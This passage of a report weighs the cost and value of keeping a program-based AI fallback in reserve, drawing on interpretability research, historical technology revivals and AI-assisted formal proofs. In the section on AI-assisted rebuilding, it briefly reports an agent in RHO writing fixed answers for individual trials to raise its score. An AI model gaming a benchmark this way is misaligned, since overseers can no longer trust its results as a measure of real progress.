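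Programs do well at language tasks that follow regular rules. FlashFill fills in spreadsheet columns from a few examples, and the symbolic solvers that coding agents wrote for Naik and colleagues predicted how the sounds of words change over time. But no program-based system comes close to today's language models at open-ended conversation, and nothing in the work on library learning suggests that one soon will. Cyc's specialists spent decades writing down common sense but never produced a system that could talk about whatever a user brought up.

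Control is more promising because engineers often know exactly which quantities matter. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a neural network to play a toy version of the video game Pong, then built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, that imitated it. The tree played as well as the network, and they proved that it never loses. But it received the state of the game as a few numbers and didn't have to interpret the screen.

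Programs may also suit science, because scientists often want a formula as the answer. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to search for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. The adapted version rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy data. Case and Danger describe their project as a proof of concept and don't conclude that AI should go back to being purely symbolic.

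The earlier estimates of a reserve's value assumed a 20% chance that the fallback would work, but the chance depends on the job. Programs that do calculations, process forms or control machines through simple sensors already work, so the chance should be much higher for those jobs. For a general assistant that understands speech and pictures, it should be close to zero if the fallback can't use neural networks. A funder could reasonably count only the first group of jobs, which would raise the chance of success and lower the value of each year.

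### Seventeen million lines

A fallback might still be worth having for its transparency. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 shows that a proof can be checkable but far from readable. Lean checked all of it, but it ran to 17 million lines, more than eight times the length of Mathlib.

Someone reading a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to finish it. Five days after the release, a version of only 76,000 lines appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer. The same reader could finish that version in a little over five weeks, but might not understand it at that pace, since a line of formal proof can take much longer than ten seconds to follow.

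The short version suggests that when a machine produces a proof or program nobody can read, an equivalent hundreds of times shorter may exist. DreamCoder shortens its own solutions on a small scale by rewriting them with shared fragments. But someone has to do the shortening, and the best tools for it might be language models, which would be unavailable if people had just switched them off in a crisis.

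Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. The Riemann hypothesis has a precise statement, short enough for experts to compare with the version that Lean checked, and they can then trust the result without reading the proof. Few people could write an equally precise statement of what a hospital's billing program should do. A machine could verify specific requirements, such as never billing a patient twice for the same treatment, but it would miss any error that nobody had thought to rule out.

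A checkable system may therefore satisfy one kind of transparency rule and fail another. A proof is enough to show an engineer that a controller stays below a given speed, but a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them needs an explanation, which a million lines of verified code don't provide.

### What a growing library does to the reader

Case and Danger describe AlexNot's reasoning as 100% human-readable. That is plausible for a program that solves one small puzzle. A fallback that did many kinds of work would need a large library, and a reader would have to understand that library as well as the program.

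DreamCoder's sorting program is short because it relies on saved routines that call other saved routines. A reader who already knows these routines can understand the program at a glance, but anyone else must work down through each one. If every routine in a library called three others and the calls went four levels deep, a reader might have to look up as many as 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 routines to understand a single program, or fewer if some routines called the same ones.

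Programmers routinely work with deep libraries, but the routines in them have names and documentation, and people chose them because they made sense. A system that saves whatever shortens its solutions might save half of one familiar idea joined to half of another. LILO, the successor to DreamCoder, partly remedies this by using a language model to document its library. The descriptions would remain if the language model later became unavailable, but a reader would have to trust them or test them.

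Reading code can also be a poor way to find out what it does. Nguyen and Trinh generated 89,600 small programs for making artificial ARC puzzles, no two with the same code structure. On a fixed set of test inputs, about 39% behaved like another program in the collection, either exactly or after a rotation or reflection. A person comparing the code of two such programs could easily have thought they behaved differently.

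Tests like these could help a reserve by letting a machine find duplicates and keep the library small. They required no neural network, and building all 12,000 rules in the final collection took only 55.9 hours on 14 processors. A funder who cares about readability could pay for this maintenance, which is unlikely to happen if the library grows unattended.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, who proposed banning black boxes where a readable model does equally well, argues against trusting explanations added afterwards. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision usually can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

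She also argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can take more than a hundred factors into account. Rudin and her colleagues found three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of earlier offenses, that were about as accurate. She argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

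Her argument is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income, age or blood pressure. It applies much less to puzzles, pictures or conversation, where no known simple model comes close to matching the most accurate ones. Even for tables, finding the simple model can take a lot of computation and expert judgment.

People may also get less out of a readable model than its designers hope. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this by having 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw how it calculated its answer, while others saw only the result.

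Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, these participants were less likely to correct for it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Those models were simple sums, far easier to read than a program that calls dozens of learned routines. The participants were not experts and had little at stake, so auditors with time and training might do better. Still, the experiments suggest that developers should test a reserve's programs on the people who would have to inspect them. They could give auditors programs with planted errors and measure how many errors the auditors find as the library grows. A funder could then measure readability before a trigger, along with accuracy and cost.

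### Replacing parts of a neural network with code

The transparency advantage could also shrink if researchers learned to read neural networks. Networks already produce more readable material than they used to. GPT-6 Astra keeps compact symbolic notes on the rules of each game it plays. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds this "extraordinarily vindicating", but he also regrets that people outside OpenAI know so little about how the system works. Someone reading the notes can't be sure what else influenced the network's moves.

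*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) is an attempt to interpret the network itself. It studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on when it processes the next one. A model has many heads, and each produces a table of weights. One head might put nearly all its weight on the previous word, and another on the subject of the sentence.

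To describe a head, the researchers record its weights on some simple children's stories and show a summary to a large language model. The language model writes a Python program that takes a sentence and tries to produce the same weights. After one round of revision, the researchers compare the program's weights with the real ones:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights ÷ sum of the larger weights

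For example, suppose a head gives three words the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program gives them 1, 0 and 0. The smaller of the two weights for each word add up to 0.7 and the larger to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%, where 100% is a perfect match.

Hayes and colleagues wrote programs for all 1,664 heads in four small models, at a cost of about $150. In the three models that generate text, the best program for each head had an average overlap of roughly 60% to 80%. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose by as little as 16% on average. With 30% to 40% of their heads replaced, the models still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

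This partly answers Rudin's objection. An ordinary explanation is separate from the network it describes and may be wrong about it. Here the program itself produces the output, so a person who reads it is reading what runs.

It is much harder to say how much of the network the programs explain. Many of the heads that were easiest to replace put their weight on the first word, whatever the sentence. In TinyLlama, one of the four models, switching off the most replaceable quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. For almost every head in TinyLlama and GPT-2, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. This helps if the goal is a small set of reusable programs, but it means the method seldom found the best description of a head by studying that head.

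The programs also describe only which tokens an attention head attends to. The network still determines what information the head passes on, and the rest of the model, which contains most of its weights, stays as opaque as before. Some of the programs can call spaCy, a grammar analysis library that commonly relies on neural networks. The largest model in the study had three billion weights, far fewer than leading models have, but the average overlap was higher in the larger models, so size alone may not prevent the method from working.

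At present, a network treated in this way would still fail a rule that people must be able to read the whole system. If researchers could someday replace every part of the network, they would have turned it into a program, and people would have a fallback without building one separately. But that program might be too long for anyone to read. The work also requires much the same skills as program synthesis, since both need people who can search for short programs and check what they do.

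### Which systems would survive which trigger

How much of a fallback remained usable would depend on where its programs came from. The table assumes that a transparency rule covers every system in operation but not the tools developers used beforehand, and that a crisis puts large models out of use but leaves small ones legal. A stall would leave existing networks available, so the entries for that trigger cover whether the system would add anything to them.

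| Source of the programs | Stall | Transparency rule | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure search, as in AlexNot | Usable, but too weak to replace existing networks outside narrow jobs | Usable while programs and libraries stay short enough to read | Usable, and can still produce new programs for narrow jobs |
| Search guided by a small network, as in DreamCoder | Usable, and may add something where examples are few and the data are clean | Finished programs are usable; the network may break the rule if the system keeps searching while in operation | Usable, and can still produce new programs if the team can train the small network itself |
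| Programs that a large model writes at design time | Usable and the most capable, since the large models remain available | Usable if people can read the finished code; a proof alone may not be enough | Existing programs keep running; new ones need skilled programmers or a search tool that the model wrote earlier |

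## How long it takes to revive a neglected paradigm

After a trigger, someone would first have to demonstrate that the fallback could do the job, and then enough organizations would have to put it to use. A reserve mainly shortens the first stage. Neural networks went through both stages after most researchers gave them up in the 1990s.

### The lean years of neural networks

Neural networks were popular in the late 1980s, after researchers worked out how to train networks with several layers. By the late 1990s, according to *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), most machine-learning researchers had abandoned them, and specialists in vision and speech ignored them. Rival methods were easier to train and did about as well on the small data sets of the time.

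Work on neural networks never died out completely. In the late 1990s, a neural network was reading more than 10% of the checks written in the United States. Universities also kept teaching the subject. *The Toronto Region AI origin story*, an article by the city's promotional body, Toronto Global, describes how academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Ray Reiter and Hector Levesque continued to train students when research money dried up in the late 1980s. Reiter and Levesque worked on logic-based AI, so Toronto was training students in two unfashionable traditions.

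The best-known patron was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that gets much of its money from governments. Hinton joined its first program in 1987 (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). In 2004, he and others, including Yoshua Bengio, persuaded CIFAR to start a program on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years. About 15 people asked for the money, and CIFAR gave them roughly $10 million over a decade. In 2005, they held a week-long summer school for 28 students.

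About $1 million a year is very little for a program that helped change the whole field, but it wasn't the full cost, because universities paid the researchers' salaries and Hinton also had support from Canada's main science funding agency. CIFAR also had to be patient. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists the program's first renewal in 2008, four years before the result that convinced most skeptics.

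That result came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network that failed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They presented their paper that December, and Google hired all three shortly afterwards, beating Baidu, DeepMind and Microsoft, The Logic reports.

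If the neglect began around 1995, the first wait lasted 17 years. Counted from the start of CIFAR's program, it lasted eight.

### What faster chips and more data contributed

The winning network had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards. In theory, those cards were about 10,000 times as fast as a good desktop computer from 1998, which would have needed more than 150 years for the same job. The Walrus' *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think* describes building neural networks in earlier years as "agonizingly slow".

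A grant of CIFAR's size could not have produced this result in 1998. But by 2008 stores were selling graphics cards about half as fast as the ones Krizhevsky used, and in 2009 Fei-Fei Li's team published ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind the contest. The people who had kept neural network research going produced neither the cards nor the photographs. Roughly 14 of the 17 years were therefore spent waiting for chips and data, and three on the work that remained once both were available.

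The last stage took only three years partly because a reserve of skilled researchers already existed. Hinton's group knew how to train networks and had students who could adapt the methods to graphics cards. Without such people, someone would have had to relearn how to train networks first, which might have taken several more years.

CIFAR's contribution is harder to isolate because it wasn't alone in keeping neural network research going. A Swiss group that included Dan Cireșan and Jürgen Schmidhuber had also trained networks on graphics cards and won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. If CIFAR had never funded its program, the breakthrough might have come only a year or two later.

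Program-based AI can't count on more computation to revive it in the same way. A neural network with 10,000 times as much computation can become far more capable, but a brute-force search in the earlier four-operation language would only reach programs six or seven steps longer. A revival would probably have to wait for a better search method, and nobody can predict when one will arrive as reliably as they can predict next year's chips.

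### From a convincing result to everyday use

The second wait, from research result to product, was much shorter. In speech recognition, neural networks set a record on a small standard test in 2009 and were running on Android phones by 2012. In translation, researchers showed in 2014 that a neural network could translate whole sentences, and Google began switching its translation service to neural networks in September 2016.

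| Task | Convincing demonstration | Wide use | Second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2009 | 2012 | 3 years |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Translation | 2014 | 2016 | 2 years |

Companies could switch this fast because the networks were better than what they replaced and fitted into existing products. In speech recognition, the network replaced the component that estimated the sound in each slice of a recording, and the rest of the software stayed the same. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues reported that their network made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's older system, as judged by people comparing translations of simple sentences.

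A program-based fallback would usually be worse than the neural network it replaced, so few customers would hurry to adopt it after a stall. After a crisis, they might have no choice, which would speed up adoption, but each organization would still have to test the programs on its own work. For example, a hospital couldn't safely change its billing system in a weekend, even if the old one had become illegal.

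### Skills that nobody wrote down

Neural networks were revived while many of their original experts were still working. The history of nuclear weapons shows what can happen when people have good written information but lack the experience behind it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that these weapons depend partly on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would have to reinvent some of what the earlier ones knew.

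MacKenzie (1996) reprints the study, with its historical evidence, in *Knowing Machines*. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the first American bomb from a spy in 1945 and set out to copy it, which took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain started in 1947 with the help of scientists who had worked on the American project, and took five years.

Planners underestimated the number of people they would need. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people, but the technical staff grew to about 3,000. British planners expected fewer than 400 people at their atomic research establishment, including those who worked on reactors. By 1952, the British program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

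MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. One designer said that a newcomer with the right scientific background needed five years to become useful, and another thought full training might take ten. A third had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need for human judgment. America had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking.

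These durations exaggerate the effect of missing skills, because each country also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material. Some designers also had a motive to stress experience, since they opposed a ban on the tests that provided it. MacKenzie adds that people work with more confidence when they know something is possible, that related industries can supply some of the skills, and that there may be simpler routes than the one the pioneers took. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three took less time than it had. The designers he interviewed also seemed more confident that written knowledge was enough for the second step.

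A program-based fallback would have all three of those advantages. Its researchers would know what DreamCoder had achieved, they could recruit from neighboring fields such as compilers and formal verification, and many users would need something much simpler than a general AI.

### Fogbank

When the US government refurbished an old warhead called the W76, it had to relearn how to make one of its own materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, described what went wrong in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The government had made the material in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. By 2000, almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. The production buildings were gone, except for a small pilot plant.

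The responsible agency knew about the risk from the beginning. It judged two years enough to relearn the process and planned to open a new plant in March 2005. The plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. In March 2007, the last batches turned out to be faulty, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late, about two and a half years after the new plant opened and eight years after the agency had identified the risk.

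The delay cost $69 million:

- $22 million went on solving the production problems.
- $23 million went on developing a substitute material.
- $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining the technicians' skills.

Even good records might not have prevented the trouble. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (Los Alamos, 2009) explains that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern production removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written this down, and their successors had to discover it.

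The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disagrees, arguing that GAO found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. GAO's account supports both views. The agency did lack the expertise at first, but it also stopped paying for work at the pilot plant in 2003, when other programs were competing for the money. For years it neglected the substitute because it was sure it could make Fogbank again, although it had concluded in an earlier program that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. By 2009, a government spokesman was saying the Fogbank problems were solved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

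Some people have proposed that countries could give up nuclear weapons and deter one another with the ability to rebuild them, held in reserve. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning that relearning such a skill after a long absence can be "terribly hard".

### A reactor rebuilt from old reports

Molten-salt reactors went unused for longer. From 1965 to 1969, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran an experimental reactor whose fuel was dissolved in hot liquid salt instead of sealed in solid rods. The US government ended the program in the 1970s, but the program left behind a large collection of technical reports.

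The Chinese Academy of Sciences took up the idea in 2011. *Nature* reported in 2021 that China had invested about 3 billion yuan, or $500 million. Its experimental reactor, in Gansu province, first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023, more than 12 years after the program began. Oak Ridge had needed only about five years from the start of design, although its engineers had already run a small molten-salt reactor in 1954 for a project to power aircraft.

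The Oak Ridge reports described a working design and the materials it needed. But Chinese engineers didn't have the factories that had made those materials, so they had to develop their own version of the alloy that resists hot salt and find a source of suitable graphite. Licensing and construction also took time, so lost skills account for only part of the difference.

Program-based AI is easier to preserve than either technology because its main products are code. A file copied after 30 years is identical to the original, and a failed experiment may take a few seconds of computing time. But a file doesn't contain the judgment needed to tell which language suits a problem or why a search that looked promising got stuck.

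### MIRI's search for new foundations

In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to develop a new basis for AI, which is harder than reviving an old technology. The new basis would not rely on gradient descent, and people would be able to understand it from the start. The researchers wanted methods that could eventually apply as broadly as gradient descent, but they were not trying to match machine learning in efficiency or ease of use, and they did not expect their methods to classify images anytime soon (MIRI 2018).

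MIRI's researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a language that suits mathematical reasoning about programs. They wanted to avoid a return to old-fashioned symbolic AI, so their work did not test program synthesis. MIRI was optimistic at the time. It was hiring engineers, and none of its researchers expected the work to end soon.

Three years later, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope for it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong. According to MIRI (2020), they gave up partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, including on its other research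 and on moving staff during the pandemic.

MIRI had no working system to improve and no benchmark to measure partial progress. In 2018, it acknowledged that the case for its results rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. It also kept the technical details private, so outsiders couldn't find mistakes or continue the work after it stopped. Money and talented staff didn't make up for these problems within three years.

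People who wanted a narrow program-based fallback would start from a much better position because they would already have working solvers, published code and tests anyone can run. For a general program-based AI, MIRI is a closer precedent than the revival of neural networks, because no mature system of that kind has ever existed. But one small group's failure over three years is weak evidence that the goal is impossible, since neural networks also went through many three-year periods with few results.

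MIRI was unusual in announcing its failure. People write histories of neural networks because they came back, while methods that were never revived mostly go unrecorded, so a collection of famous revivals makes revival look more likely and faster than it is. Suppose three of ten attempts to revive abandoned technologies succeed, after five, eight and 12 years. A historian who knew only about the successes would report an average revival time of a little over eight years, but someone about to make another attempt should expect only a 30% chance of success.

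In the formula for the value of a reserve, the forgotten failures affect w, the chance that the fallback works, not T, the revival time saved. The famous cases are therefore useful for estimating how long a successful revival takes, but an estimate of w based on them would be too high.

### What would have to be rebuilt

People would take the longest to replace if nobody had kept up the skills. Training might still be quicker than in weapons design, since the papers are public and universities teach the basics in a single course. Fitzgerald's small synthesizer shows that one programmer can build a simple system. A good compiler engineer might learn to build narrow tools competently in a year or two, but learning to improve the search itself would take something closer to a doctorate.

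**Solvers and languages** survive as files, but a solver usually depends on other software and can stop running when that software changes. Somebody has to update it occasionally or keep a copy of everything it needs. Each new kind of job also needs its own domain-specific language, and the people who design it have to learn how the job is really done, which can mean sitting with a hospital's billing staff for several weeks.

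Learned libraries are easy to store, but each is useful only with the language the system wrote it in. If the builders change that language's basic operations, the system may have to relearn the library from the original tasks. The reserve should therefore keep the tasks and their solutions as well as the library.

**Benchmarks** can take years to build, and their results often determine what a field believes. A team of three used ImageNet to show their field that neural networks had improved. Program-based AI has good tests for puzzles and small programming problems, but few for the jobs that a fallback would take over. People could create the missing tests before a trigger, while they can still measure how well neural networks do the same work.

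**Hardware** could be one of the smallest problems or one of the largest. *The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) describes how much neural networks improved once they had suitable hardware. They need many simple calculations that can run at the same time, but the processors of the 1980s and 1990s mostly ran instructions one after another. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. By Hooker's account, another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

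Graphics cards suit program search less well because they are fastest when they apply the same instruction to many pieces of data, and different candidate programs do different things. Ordinary processors handle this well, and data centers have plenty of them, so a modest revival would need no special chips. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The Fifth Generation project is a reason not to start with special chips.

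Researchers can instead adapt the search to GPUs, which neural networks have made common. Valizadeh and Berger did this in *Search-Based Regular Expression Inference on a GPU* (2023) for regular expressions, which are short patterns that match text. They stored the candidates as long rows of ones and zeros, so the GPU could combine many of them with the same instruction. On the hardest problems, this version was on average more than 1,000 times as fast as their version for ordinary processors. The method relies on special properties of regular expressions, though, so other languages would need different methods.

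### How much AI could speed up the rebuilding

A 2026 project suggests that AI can do some of this work very quickly. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a similar project in 2024 with five years of funding, and didn't expect to finish every part of the proof in that time.

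In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, completed it in 24 days. A team led by Georges Gonthier took six years, finishing in 2012, to formalize one important part of the proof, the odd order theorem.

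Both projects resemble the easier part of a revival. The agents had a written proof to follow and could check each step by machine. Rewriting an old solver in a modern programming language is similar, because agents can compare the outputs of the two versions. The agents also coped with imperfect records. Axiom's work exposed errors in the published arguments, although most were minor.

Both projects built on existing work. The Fermat proof, for example, used the proof checker Lean and could draw on its library, Mathlib. Without such tools, the agents would have had to build them first, or people would have had to check the work by hand.

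AI can also find ideas that nobody has written down. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, with a formal version for Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude, again with no finished argument to copy.

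So AI could plausibly invent the better search method that program-based AI needs, but it would be difficult to recognize success. A checker can verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the hypothesis is stated exactly, whereas nobody has defined exactly what it means for a system to learn a useful library for ordinary office work. Benchmarks are a substitute, but an agent can raise its score without improving the method. In RHO, for example, an agent kept writing fixed answers for individual trials.

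The speed-up also differs greatly between kinds of work. Axiom's agents formalized a much longer proof in about a ninetieth of the time that Gonthier's team had spent on its part, a speed-up of at least 90. For AI research as a whole, the AI Futures Project's estimate for one leading company was only 1.7. If t₁ is the time that people would need to rebuild known things, t₂ the time for open research, and t₃ the time for steps that AI can hardly hurry, such as trials in hospitals, the total with AI help is

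T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃

where s₁ and s₂ are the speed-ups for the first two kinds of work. Suppose each kind would take two years without AI. With speed-ups of 90 and 1.7, the total falls from six years to about 3.2. Rebuilding takes only eight days of that. Making the rebuilding ten times faster still would save about a week, whereas raising the research speed-up to 10 would save almost a year.

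None of this help would be available in a crisis that put large models out of use, unless governments allowed a few supervised models to help build their replacements.

### Estimated revival times

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, since nobody seems to have published any. Each is measured from the decision to switch and assumes the revival succeeds. "Narrow jobs" include processing forms and controlling a machine through simple sensors. The last column is for a system that learns a large library and uses it across many fields.

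| Situation | Narrow jobs: demonstration | Narrow jobs: wide use | General system: demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve and AI help | 1–3 months | 7–21 months | 1–9 years |
| AI help, no reserve | 3–9 months | 9–27 months | 1.5–10 years |
| Reserve, no AI help | 6–12 months | 2.5–4 years | 5–15 years |
| Neither | 2–4 years | 4–7 years | 10–20 years |

For narrow jobs without AI help, the second wait, for testing and adoption, is two to three years, as it was for neural networks. Keeping a reserve doesn't shorten this wait, because its length depends mostly on the users. Without a reserve, the first wait is longer because people have to learn the skills and repair the tools. AI help is assumed to cut the second wait to between six and 18 months, because agents could adapt the programs to each organization but could not skip the trials.

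The figures for a general system are much less certain. The eight years between the start of CIFAR's program and the ImageNet result fall within the range for a reserve without AI help, but neural networks benefited from chips and data that had no equivalent in program search. The estimate without a reserve adds five years for training researchers, because one weapons designer thought a newcomer needed that long to become useful. With AI help, the low end assumes that agents find the missing ideas quickly, and the high end assumes that they speed up research by a factor of only 1.7, as estimated for one company.

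For narrow jobs, a reserve saves two to six months if AI can help and 1.5 to three years if it can't. The earlier calculation by trigger assumed savings of six months and six years, respectively. Six months is at the top of the range, and six years is too high even for a general system, where the reserve saves about five years.

Most of the reserve's estimated benefit came from a crisis that takes large models out of use. If the reserve saves 1.5 to three years in that case instead of six, and the other inputs stay the same, the benefit from a crisis drops from $60 million a year to between $15 million and $30 million. The total for all four triggers drops from $71 million to between $26 million and $41 million, which is less than the assumed cost of $50 million. A reserve for narrow jobs would be worth keeping only if it cost less or if the jobs were worth more than $5 billion a year.

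## What a reserve costs, what form it could take and what harm it could do

A reserve could cost less than $50 million a year. A funder could spend $100,000 a year on storing old code, or $5 million on a few university groups. The sensible amount depends on how much revival time each option would save.

### Why an archive is not enough

An archive of code, papers and solved problems is the cheapest form of reserve, partly because researchers have already put much of the material online. Case and Danger, for instance, released AlexNot for anyone to use and included an app that runs on people's own computers. A part-time archivist could collect such projects and keep copies in several places for about $100,000 a year.

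Stored solvers don't keep running for long without upkeep. If a solver relies on ten outside components, and each has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a change that breaks the solver, the chance that the solver still runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after one year and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, after five. The archivist can avoid most of this by storing every component with the solver. But even a working program is of little use to a hospital unless someone knows how to adapt it to the hospital's billing rules. China's molten-salt reactor team still needed 12 years even with a large collection of old reports.

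An archive would save more time if it included failed attempts, because a new team might otherwise spend months finding out why an approach gets stuck. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so the archivist would have to interview them while they still remember.

### Students, tools and prizes

University groups preserve the skills by teaching them to students. The US defense research agency DARPA funds this kind of work through CLARA, a new project on combining machine learning with logical reasoning. Each team can receive at most $2 million over two years, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). At that rate, five groups would cost $5 million a year. If each had five doctoral students who took five years to finish, the groups would produce about five new experts a year. A two-year grant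 is too short for this because it ends before a student who starts with it can graduate.

Tools and benchmarks need permanent staff, whom funders often forget. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, which develops open-source tools for proving that software and control systems are safe. In a 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA planned for a new nonprofit to take over maintenance of the code in August or September 2027. ARIA canceled the call in November 2025, before choosing anyone to set up the nonprofit. The project ends in late 2027, and its updated plan (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) lists maintenance among the unresolved questions. Six engineers at $300,000 each could maintain a modest set of tools for about $2 million a year.

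Benchmarks also go out of use. ARC Prize is retiring the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from its official contest after 2026. They have become too easy for the best neural systems, but they could still measure progress in program search for years. Someone would have to keep the hidden puzzles secret and run the tests.

Prizes attract people cheaply because most entrants fund their own work. ARC Prize offered $2 million in 2026 and expected leading entrants to publish their code. The largest prizes can also go unclaimed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserved $700,000 for a score of 100% on the games, but Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

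However, an open prize rewards whichever method wins. ARC Prize awarded its first $37,500 milestone prize for the games in the summer of 2026, and all three winning entries ran on language models. The top one, also by Tufa Labs, had a small model write and run Python. The team found that the model played worse with hand-built tools. A prize meant to preserve program search would have to ban language models. The organizers could enforce the ban while an entry runs, but they couldn't stop contestants from using language models to write the code beforehand.

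### A test of readiness

A fallback that nobody has tested under realistic conditions might fail when people need it. A funder could check periodically by having a small team build a useful system without large models. AlexNot is the closest to such a trial so far, but Claude models helped its two builders with the code and research, so it doesn't show how long the work would have taken without that help.

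The exercise might work like this:

1. Outsiders choose a real but narrow job, such as checking insurance claims, and prepare test cases. They keep the job secret until the first day.
2. Two teams of six engineers work separately for three months on computers that can't reach a large model. One team has the reserve's tools, libraries and experts. The other has only ordinary programming software.
3. The outsiders record when each team's system first reaches the required accuracy, and ask auditors to look for planted errors in its code.

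The second team is essential because the reserve should be judged only by the time it saves. If the team with the reserve finished in six weeks and the other in ten, the reserve saved four weeks. If both took ten, good programmers could have done the job just as fast without it. A single result could be luck, so the funder would have to look at several years' results together. The rules could also change from year to year, for instance to permit networks small enough for a team to train on its own.

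DARPA plans something similar for CLARA, with two hackathons in which teams tackle scenarios written by independent evaluators. The evaluators will start writing only after the teams have proposed their own problems, which makes it harder for a team to tailor its method to the test. Teams may use language models, so the hackathons won't measure readiness for a crisis, but DARPA could run a version that bans them. It has set aside at most $60,000 per team for winning both hackathons. A full three-month exercise with 12 engineers, each earning $300,000 a year, would cost about $900,000 in salaries.

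### What each form would save

The table gives this report's own estimates for narrow jobs in a crisis that makes large models unusable. The working system includes a permanent team of ten and a yearly exercise.

| Form of reserve | Yearly cost | Revival time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | $0.1 million | 0–3 months |
| Prizes | $1 million | 0–6 months |
| Maintained tools and benchmarks | $2 million | 3–9 months |
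| Five university groups | $5 million | 9–18 months |
| Working system, tested every year | $4 million | 12–24 months |
| All five | About $12 million | 1.5–3 years |

The savings overlap, so the combined saving is less than the sum of the separate ones. A team with a working system, for example, has already done much of what an archive would help it do. The working system looks like the best value, but it would eventually run short of staff if no university trained replacements.

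All five together would cost about a quarter of the $50 million assumed earlier, and their estimated benefit of $26 million to $41 million a year would be two to three times the cost. If AI were available to help with the rebuilding, the five would save only two to six months, and a funder who expected to have that help could reasonably pay for only the archive and the tools.

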